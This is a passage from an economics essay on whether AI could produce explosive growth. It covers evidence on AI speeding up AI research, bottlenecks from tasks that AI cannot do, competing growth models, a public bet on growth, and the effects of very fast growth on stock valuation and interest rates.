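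About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This may be compatible with the earlier report. Ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing just to maintain steady progress, and AI may now be supplying part of that growth. AI's contribution could also have increased during the autumn. But Kavukcuoglu was giving his own judgement, whereas the October report at least referred to a measured trend.

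The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate.

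Spending more on computers can also speed up a company's progress, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

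Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with otherwise unchanged progress, but that this explanation fails once the unreleased internal models are included.

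Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an August document, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used a private version of that document to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Some forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

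Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025, which Anthropic doubts, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

This evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't show whether the software ratio is above one. A large increase in research effort makes progress faster at first whatever the ratio is. The ratio matters later, when progress either keeps accelerating or slows down again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A second year of faster growth without a matching increase in computing power would be much stronger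 evidence for the loop.

Current AI also seems to be much better at some parts of research than others. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement. The test covers a single invention, and the models may do better on others. Still, the result suggests that AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, whereas the six-year simulation assumes that it has replaced them in software. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but reports that it is less well understood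 how much faster AI would then improve.

For growth to keep accelerating across the wider economy, AI would also have to speed up research outside computing. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory experiments. Jones had raised this problem in the review of Davidson's work. Many theories can fit the same facts, so researchers need new data to choose between them, and collecting data takes time. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

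## Whether the tasks AI cannot do hold growth down

An AI physicist waiting for a particle collider illustrates a general objection to explosive growth. If people still have to do some of the work, and nothing else can easily replace it, then speeding up everything else adds less and less to output. The objection is sound, and it means that partial automation can raise output only so far. But it doesn't limit how fast output can reach that level, so a few years of very fast growth remain possible if automation spreads quickly.

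### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of work with slow productivity growth to become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending. The economist William Baumol described it in the 1960s, using live music as an example. A Haydn string quartet still takes four players about as long to perform as it did two centuries ago. Yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's, because otherwise few people would become musicians. Live music has therefore become much more expensive relative to factory goods.

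Suppose a carpenter makes ten chairs a day, a barber gives ten haircuts a day, and both charge $20 for each. If carpenters become twice as productive and earn twice as much, barbers' pay has to double too, or they will become carpenters. A chair still costs $20, but a haircut now costs $40. If people buy equal numbers of each, haircuts rise from half of their spending to two-thirds. Nobody is worse off, since a day's pay buys as many haircuts as before and twice as many chairs. Similarly, manufacturing's share of GDP in rich countries has fallen largely because goods have become cheap, not because factories make fewer of them.

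National growth slows when the industries that improve fastest make up a shrinking share of spending. An industry growing 20 percent a year adds 10 percentage points to national growth if it accounts for half of spending, but only 0.2 points if it accounts for 1 percent.

Computers are the best precedent. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes this comparison and suggests that few people in 1970 would have predicted that growth would simply continue at 2 percent. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers and related equipment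 rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent because prices fell faster than the quantity of computing grew. The figures come from 2024 statistics, so they miss most of the boom in AI data centres.

### What happens when half the work becomes free

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, its use rises by only about 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, so spending on it falls. At an elasticity of 2, its use rises by about 20 percent and spending on it grows.

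Take an economy with two kinds of task, each accounting for half of spending. AI can do the first kind, and only people can do the second. Call the amounts of work done *A* and *B*, and set both to 1 at the start. At an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula for combining them becomes

output = 2 ÷ (1/*A* + 1/*B*)

If AI doubles *A* while *B* stays at 1, output rises to 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. If *A* becomes infinite, 1/*A* falls to zero and output reaches 2, so making half of the economy's work free at most doubles output. At an elasticity of 2, the formula is the square of the average of √*A* and √*B*, which grows without limit as *A* does.

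| Amount of AI's kind of work | Output, elasticity 0.5 | AI tasks' share of spending | Output, elasticity 2 | AI tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 1.46 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% | Unlimited | 100% |

At the lower elasticity, the first doubling of AI's work adds a third to output. Raising AI's work from 10 to 100 times its starting level adds only 9 percent, because almost all spending has by then moved to the tasks that people do. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the spending shares would stay at 50 percent, and output would again have no limit.

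For any elasticity *σ* below 1, if tasks with a share *s* of spending become free, output rises to at most

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

times its old level. This is the simplest version, and it is pessimistic in one respect, because the people who used to do AI's tasks do nothing afterwards. If all the workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *σ*), and output in the example rises fourfold instead of twofold. In practice, the gain would probably be somewhere in between, since an accountant can't become an electrician in a month.

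### Published estimates of the elasticity

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that finds an average of 0.3, a 2025 paper that finds about 0.4 to 0.5, and a 2021 paper that finds 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also automate more tasks when labour is expensive, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. They use 0.3 in their own model.

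All of these estimates are below 1, so economists have good reason to expect bottlenecks. But the effect on output varies widely between 0.3 and 0.7. If the tasks that account for half of spending become free and the displaced workers stay idle, output rises by 35 percent at 0.3 and fivefold at 0.7.

The elasticity estimates also come from small, ordinary changes in wages and prices, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if the supply of lawyers or programmers rose a thousandfold at almost no cost. Nobody has observed a change like that. Firms might find ways to reorganise around the plentiful work, as audiences did when recordings let millions of people hear one quartet. Or the easy replacements might run out early, leaving tasks that have no substitute.

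### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti call tasks with an elasticity below 1 "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Code reviews that delay finished software are a milder example of a weak link.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines can replace each other completely within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. A firm automates payroll, for example, once a machine does it as cheaply as a clerk. The firm gains nothing at first, because the costs are equal, but it gains later as the machine improves faster than the clerk would have. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs.

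They also calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had only kept getting better at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. So past growth depended on automating more and more tasks.

The weakest part of this history is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually proceeded half as fast, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

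The model's projections assume that AI can also automate research, so new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more new ideas. The results depend on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving as they have across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

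The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice what the United States has had since then. Its dates are therefore too early, unless machines outside computing soon improve much faster than they have.

Even a few tasks that only people can do would eventually limit growth. If 5 percent of tasks stay that way and the rest become free, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. The tasks they suggest might remain include running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused patient at night. In the slower simulation, though, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will, so we can't tell from current growth figures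 which kind we live in.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. The journal version still says that growth might eventually exceed 5 percent a year. It also discloses that Anthropic approached Jones after the paper was in proof, and that Jones began working there in June 2026, on leave from Stanford.

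Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this argument but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones considers. The disagreement with Jones is partly about economics and partly about timing.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue more broadly against double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that such growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once, only some of which concern bottlenecks.

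The first is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. Moll and Imas instead expect AI to affect GDP only after long and variable delays. Most workers spend little time using AI, which supports this expectation so far.

The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If they don't, Baumol's problem returns. Moll and Imas expect spending to move to messy jobs that are hard to automate, to scarce physical inputs and to "relational goods", whose value depends on a human providing them. A therapist's attention may be one example. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that demand for relational goods could draw workers out of automated production, just as 40 percent of the American workforce once left the farms. However, customers may care less about whether a human provides these goods once the alternative is better and nearly free.

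Third, someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, in Imas's newsletter, quotes the writer Martin Ford's concern that the people who would lose their jobs are also the customers. The owners of the machines would receive the income instead, but they might not spend or invest it quickly enough. A firm that expects weak sales won't build a factory even if robots could run it.

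The fourth assumption is that AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. Jones points out that weak links make this risk worse, because damaging one link can be very costly. An attack that shut down the payment system for a week would stop many businesses even if their own computers still worked.

The last assumption is the feedback loop from the previous section, in which AI automates research and technology then advances explosively.

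All five conditions are much less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would have a 17 percent chance. They aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere. The fifth condition seems stronger than necessary, because one very large wave of automation could give a country several years of double-digit growth even if research never sped up.

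Moll and Imas don't present their baseline of 4 to 5 percent as a forecast, and they call the uncertainty around it enormous. They make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100. They suspect AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy, where change is slower.

### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has bet $40,000 on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties agreed to on X in August 2026. Will MacAskill, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each against $200,000 from Andrew Ho.

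The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because the comparison is with the previous peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if the probability of such a year is 20 percent. Presumably MacAskill thinks it is higher and Moll thinks it is lower, so 20 percent is neither side's estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is somewhat above 20 percent might still refuse these odds, because money would matter less to them if a boom had made them much richer.

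The bet is an imperfect test of the claim about double-digit growth. Moll would win if the economy grew 12 percent a year from 2029 to 2033, although growth that fast would refute the view that double-digit rates are extremely unlikely. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows 15.4 percent in the final year, would be close to the bet's threshold once population growth is subtracted.

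GDP might also fail to measure the change. Philip Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or an explosion in GDP without one in prosperity. If AI makes a thousand times as much of a good and the price collapses, the good's weight in GDP growth soon becomes tiny, however much people value having it.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

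In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs in national statistics that a singularity is on its way. He argues that the key question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. The final version of the paper appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes the simulation behind the tests. The number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, spending moves towards the improving input. Capital's share of income rises and growth speeds up, even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

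Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data contradicted four of them. For instance, the model predicted that productivity growth would be accelerating, but it was slowing, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post that summarises the tests. The model also predicted that capital's share of income would approach 100 percent. The post concludes from the results that a singularity is not near, meaning not before 2100.

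Newer figures are a little more favourable to a singularity. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, although most of the pickup is probably unrelated to generative AI. Capital's share of income in private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 percent. The share of income paid to computers has fallen, which is evidence against a singularity because an elasticity above 1 would have made it rise.

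These tests would have given decades of warning if computers had gradually been taking over the economy, but they are less informative about AI that can't replace most workers in one year and can a few years later.

### Fast automation and the GATE model

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that, under the same formula, even a limited gain in output can mean very fast growth if it comes quickly. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks free and the elasticity is 0.5, so output can only double. Doubling over 30 years would add 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, which would be welcome but not dramatic. Doubling over five years would add 15 points. If the displaced workers also found new work and output quadrupled in those five years, growth would be 32 percent a year, enough to count as explosive if it happened worldwide. This would still be a one-time rise in the level of output, so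 the extra growth would end when the wave of automation did.

In Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), growth in world output can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of those tasks. GATE also produced the highest of the 14 forecasts that Cunningham collected.

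The model produces this result even though it includes bottlenecks. Its substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of 1 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.61, which is within the published range. Growth is fast in the model because AI workers multiply far faster than people can, as companies build more chips, the chips improve, and better algorithms get more work out of each chip.

The pace depends on enormous investment. In the model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Actual plans were far smaller. One of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate project, was for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho see the difference partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but admit they can't fully explain it. The model may well leave out something that investors can see.

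They tested three frictions that the default version ignores. AI developers may capture only part of the value they create and so invest less. Investors may be unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks. Workers who lose their tasks may never move to other tasks. With all three frictions included, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

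Other omissions are probably more important for the next ten years. The model leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy. In the model, a task counts as automated once AI can do it, but firms can take years to start using AI for work it already does well. The model also leaves out the robots that manual tasks would require and companies with enough market power to restrict supply. Some omissions, however, make the model too cautious. It doesn't include general growth in TFP or the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more computers.

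GATE's default version predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model is therefore poor evidence about when growth will speed up, but better evidence that ordinary bottlenecks don't rule out very fast growth, even when AI can do less than half of all work. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen.

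### Where the two sides differ

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the dispute largely to the weight that economists put on weak links. We can use the earlier formula to compare this disagreement with those about how much work AI will do and how fast it will spread. The table below assumes that AI makes a share of all work free, that everyone it displaces moves to the remaining tasks, and that labour is the only input. The growth rates are therefore upper limits for each case, and they exclude ordinary growth from other sources.

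| Share of work AI does | Elasticity | Output rises to | Annual growth if it takes 5 years | Annual growth if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.7 times | 11% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 2.4 times | 20% | 4.6% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 3.7 times | 30% | 6.8% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 9.9 times | 58% | 12% |

The second row, spread over five years, comes close to GATE's result. The first row, spread over 20 years and added to ordinary growth of 2 percent, falls within Moll and Imas's baseline. Moving from the second result to the first requires a lower elasticity and slower diffusion, but no change in how much work AI eventually does. Diffusion makes the bigger difference. Robots and physical limits matter mainly through the first column, because without capable robots AI can't do much more than the cognitive part of the work.

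Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may differ more in the beliefs they started with than in their beliefs about AI. That would help explain why years of argument have changed so few minds. Some of the numbers in the table will become easier to measure, though. Surveys can already track how quickly firms hand over work that AI is able to do. We will learn how replaceable tasks are once AI has made some large category of work cheap, such as programming or legal drafting. If total spending on that work then shrinks, as it did for computers, the bottlenecks are real, but if demand grows enough that spending rises, they are weaker than most economists think.

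## Why very fast growth strains stock valuation formulas

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect and the return they require. Very fast growth would probably raise both, so shareholders would not necessarily double their money if AI doubled a country's output in five years. The best-known formula for valuing shares gives no meaningful price once growth reaches the required return. The theory behind the formula still works, but its results depend heavily on how interest rates respond. In the examples below, the same 15-year boom can raise share prices by about 70 percent or cut them by more than 60 percent.

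### Discounted cash flow

An investor who can earn 8 percent a year elsewhere will pay only $92.59 today for $100 due in a year, because $92.59 invested at 8 percent grows to $100. By the same reasoning, $100 due in ten years is worth $46 today, and $100 due in 30 years is worth $10. Discounted cash flow valuation converts every payment an asset will make into today's money in this way and adds up the results. For a share that pays dividends *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, the sum is

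price = *D*₁/(1 + *r*) + *D*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *D*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. It equals the interest rate on safe government bonds plus an equity premium, the extra return investors want for the risk of owning shares.

Nobody can forecast every future dividend separately, so analysts often assume that dividends grow at a constant rate *g* forever. Each term is then (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*) times the one before, and the endless sum simplifies to

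price = next year's dividend ÷ (*r* − *g*)

With a dividend of $1 next year and a discount rate of 8 percent, the formula gives these prices.

| Dividend growth | Price |
|---|---|
| 3% | $20 |
| 5% | $33 |
| 7% | $100 |
| 7.5% | $200 |
| 8% or more | No finite price |

Adding half a percentage point of growth raises the price by 11 percent if growth starts at 3 percent, but doubles it if growth starts at 7 percent. In his lecture slides *Terminal Value*, Damodaran calls this a mathematical trap because the formula gives a negative price when *g* is above *r*. At 9 percent growth, the price would be minus $100, which is meaningless because each discounted dividend is larger than the one before and the sum grows without limit.

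### How much of the price lies far in the future

Few companies grow at one steady rate, so analysts usually forecast cash flows for five or ten years and apply the constant-growth formula only to the years after that. The value of those later years is called the terminal value.

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 next year, raise it by 15 percent a year until year 10, and then raise it by 4 percent a year forever. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the first ten dividends are worth $12.48 today. The dividend in year 11 is $3.66, so at the end of year 10 the share should sell for $3.66 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or about $91, which is worth $42.37 today. The share is therefore worth $54.85, and 77 percent of that is terminal value, the value today of all dividends after year 10. An extra percentage point of annual growth would raise the price by 7 percent if it came during the first ten years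 and by 27 percent if it came afterwards.

The terminal value is large for slower-growing companies too. If dividends grow by 3 percent a year throughout, 62 percent of the price comes from dividends after year 10. In Damodaran's examples, which forecast five years ahead, the terminal value makes up at least 75 percent of the total. It can exceed 100 percent for fast-growing companies, which may need more cash at first than they produce. Damodaran doesn't consider the terminal value's large share a flaw, because shareholders earn most of their money from rising prices. Price rises supplied about 70 percent of the return on American shares over ten-year periods between 1928 and 2015.

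### Why no company can outgrow the economy forever

Suppose a company's profits equal 0.1 percent of GDP and grow by 10 percent a year, while the economy grows by 4 percent. After about 123 years, its profits would exceed GDP. *Closure in Valuation*, a textbook chapter by Damodaran, therefore caps long-run growth at the growth rate of the economy. Most mature companies should grow more slowly than that, since young companies account for part of the economy's growth.

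In ordinary times this cap also keeps *g* below *r*, because interest rates tend to follow economic growth and investors want a higher return from shares than from bonds. That extra return is needed because bond yields alone can be lower than growth. From 1954 to 2015, the American economy grew by 6.7 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, while ten-year government bonds yielded 5.9 percent.

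If the economy grew by 15 percent a year, dividends could also grow by 15 percent a year indefinitely without any company outgrowing the economy. If investors still required a return of only 8 percent, no price would be too high for an ordinary share. But that couldn't last, because people would borrow as much as they could to buy shares, and the competition for loans would push up interest rates.

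A temporary boom causes no such problem, even if the discount rate stays the same. If dividends grow by 15 percent a year for 15 years and by 3 percent afterwards, a share with a first dividend of $1 is worth $68 at a discount rate of 8 percent, compared with $20 if growth is always 3 percent. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) derives a general price formula for cases where a new technology raises dividend growth for a limited time.

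### How faster growth changes the discount rate

The $68 is almost certainly too high, because interest rates wouldn't stay the same during such a boom. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now. Lenders can then charge more. Economists usually express this with a simple rule:

interest rate = impatience + *c* × expected growth in consumption per person

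Impatience is the interest rate people would require even if they expected no growth. The constant *c* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consuming little now and a lot later. With impatience of 1 percent and a *c* of 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when people expect 2 percent growth and 16 percent when they expect 15 percent.

Whether share prices rise or fall depends on *c*. Faster growth raises *g*, and it raises *r* by *c* times as much. If *c* is 1, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the price. The table applies this rule to the 15-year boom, assuming that consumption and dividends both grow by 15 percent a year instead of 3, the equity premium doesn't change, and the discount rate returns to 8 percent after the boom.

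| *c* | Discount rate during the boom | Share price | Change from $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | $34 | +72% |
| 1 | 20% | $19 | −6% |
| 2 | 32% | $7 | −63% |

Economists disagree about the value of *c*. In an appendix on share prices to an online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite John Cochrane's view that faster growth would in practice lower prices, which corresponds to a *c* above 1. Partly for this reason, they consider share prices a poor guide to how soon investors expect very capable AI. Interest rates are easier to interpret in theory. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that standard theory predicts much higher rates if people expect AI to speed up growth greatly. The theory predicts the same if they expect AI to cause human extinction, because people save less if they may not live to spend the money.

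Interest rates could rise by a very large amount. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), growth of 30 percent a year leads to interest rates of about 35 percent, which fits a *c* of roughly 1.

But the rule treats everyone as one average consumer. If AI makes the owners of computers rich while workers lose their wages, many people will want to save more and will value safe assets highly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The safe interest rate falls to near zero, but the equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Investors would therefore still require a return of at least 20 percent from shares, so a low safe rate wouldn't by itself make shares expensive. *What Investment Data Implies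 about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates a much smaller rise in the premium, about 3 points, and a rise of about half a point in the safe rate.

### Who would receive the gains

So far we have assumed that dividends grow as fast as the economy. Today's shareholders would get less if the gains went to other people.

*One Quadrillion Dollars* (Wolfers and Vanek Smith, 2026) illustrates the amounts involved. If AI permanently made the United States 50 percent more productive, it would add about $15 trillion a year to output. Valued like a bond that pays 5 percent interest, that income is worth about $300 trillion. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or half a percent of that sum. On the same 5 percent basis, profits of $75 billion a year would justify the valuation. A company could therefore be worth its price while earning very little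 of what AI adds to the economy, but even large gains from AI would not guarantee it any profit.

Customers receive the gains when competing firms pass lower costs on as lower prices. New companies can also take some of the gains. Suppose that in the 15 percent boom, existing companies' dividends grow by only 10 percent a year because new ones take the rest. With a *c* of 1, an existing share would then be worth $12, compared with $20 without any boom. The new companies might include today's AI laboratories. According to FintecDaily's *传奇投资人Druckenmiller几乎清仓美股* (2026), the investor Stanley Druckenmiller suggested in November 2026 that the laboratories could stop charging for each use of their models and sell finished work instead, or enter industries such as cybersecurity and health care to compete for profits there.

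Profits could also grow faster than GDP for a while if shareholders gained at workers' expense, as they do in Anthropic's extreme scenario. But if capital now receives 40 percent of income, raising its share to 100 percent would increase its income relative to GDP only 2.5 times, and this could happen only once. Governments might well intervene before then. Chow and colleagues think a state could try to nationalise a company that developed AI this powerful, or take its profits to share them more widely.

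### The argument that no competitive advantage would last

Investors valuing a successful company ordinarily assume that it can fend off competitors for many years through advantages such as a strong brand or a product that is hard to copy. Chamath Palihapitiya, the founder of the investment firm Social Capital, questioned this assumption in *The Collapse Of Terminal Value*, a post on X on 16 March 2026. He imagined that AI makes it so cheap to overtake a market leader that nobody can predict a company's cash flow more than about five years ahead. Each company that used AI to displace a rival would soon face a competitor with a better model. Investors would then pay only for the cash a business could produce in the near term.

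Palihapitiya starts from a required return of about 9 percent. At that rate, a stable business with no growth is worth roughly 11 times its yearly free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. If AI has a 20 percent chance of making the business obsolete each year, its expected life is about five years, and five years of cash flow are worth 3.9 times one year's. The multiple is about 2.8 if the yearly chance is 30 percent, and about 6.5 if it is 10 percent. At a multiple of 5, the companies in the S&P 500 index would be worth $14 trillion instead of $58 trillion.

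This calculation treats an expected life of five years as if every company lasted exactly five. It is more accurate to weight each year's cash flow by the chance that the company is still there to earn it. If next year's cash flow is safe and there is no growth, the multiple is

1 ÷ (*r* + yearly chance of displacement)

so the risk of displacement works like an addition to the discount rate. The corrected multiples are slightly lower than Palihapitiya's, but growth can raise them considerably.

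| Yearly chance of displacement | Palihapitiya's multiple | Corrected, no growth | Corrected, 15% growth until displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

If AI has a 10 percent chance each year of displacing an established company, which Palihapitiya treats as about the lowest defensible figure, fast growth restores most of the value. At 20 percent or more it doesn't, so the argument depends mainly on this rate. Over ten years, a 10 percent rate would remove about two-thirds of established companies, and a 20 percent rate almost nine-tenths.

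The post's historical examples are industries that investors came to see as doomed. Newspaper companies' valuations fell from 12–15 times operating profit to 2–4 times. The price of a New York taxi permit fell from more than $1 million to less than $100,000 after Uber arrived. Oil is a weaker example. Investors valued the big producers at 4–6 times free cash flow between 2019 and 2021, but the companies earned record profits in 2022.

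The argument is also harder to apply to the whole market than to one industry. Newspapers lost their advertising largely to Google and Facebook, whose shareholders gained. Total profits fall only if customers, workers or governments receive what the displaced companies lose. Even if total profits held up, though, today's index investors would lose if the new companies were private. Some advantages may last longer than others. In *Surviving the AI Moatpocalypse*, Catalini thinks that services that direct each request to a suitable AI model would be easy to copy, while the applications that customers use directly might be protected from competition, at least temporarily.

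Climateer Invest's *If AI Makes Every Moat Temporary* (2026) notes that Palihapitiya presented the scenario as a thought experiment, not a forecast. Palihapitiya expects it to be self-defeating. AI companies were spending $300 billion to $500 billion a year on infrastructure that takes 7 to 15 years to pay off. If investors stopped paying for distant profits, that spending would dry up, AI would improve more slowly and established companies would look safe again. Palihapitiya therefore expects repeated swings in confidence and a higher equity premium, which is more plausible than a permanent collapse. Even a premium 2 percentage points higher would cut the $20 share in the first table to about $14.

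### AI shares as insurance

Investors who expect AI to harm them might still pay a high price for AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a household that depends partly on wages and faces a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by 20 percent.

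AI shares then work like insurance, because they pay most when the household is short of money. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the leap as before. If the yearly chance of a leap is 0.5 percent, AI shares sell for 15.5 times their dividends and other shares for 11.1 times. At 1 percent, the multiples are 26.5 and 13.3. A risk of human extinction reduces the premium on AI shares, because their payouts are worthless if nobody survives to use them.

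The premium exists mainly because the household can't buy enough of the assets that would make other people rich. Founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry privately, and some of the companies that will matter don't exist yet. Anthropic's share sale eased this problem, but the $81 billion it raised was only about 5 percent of the company's valuation.

The model shows that such a premium is possible, but there is little evidence of how large it is. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth explains part of that difference. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline and tests by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the preface, Chen identifies an error in a separate result about when households would want to block AI development.

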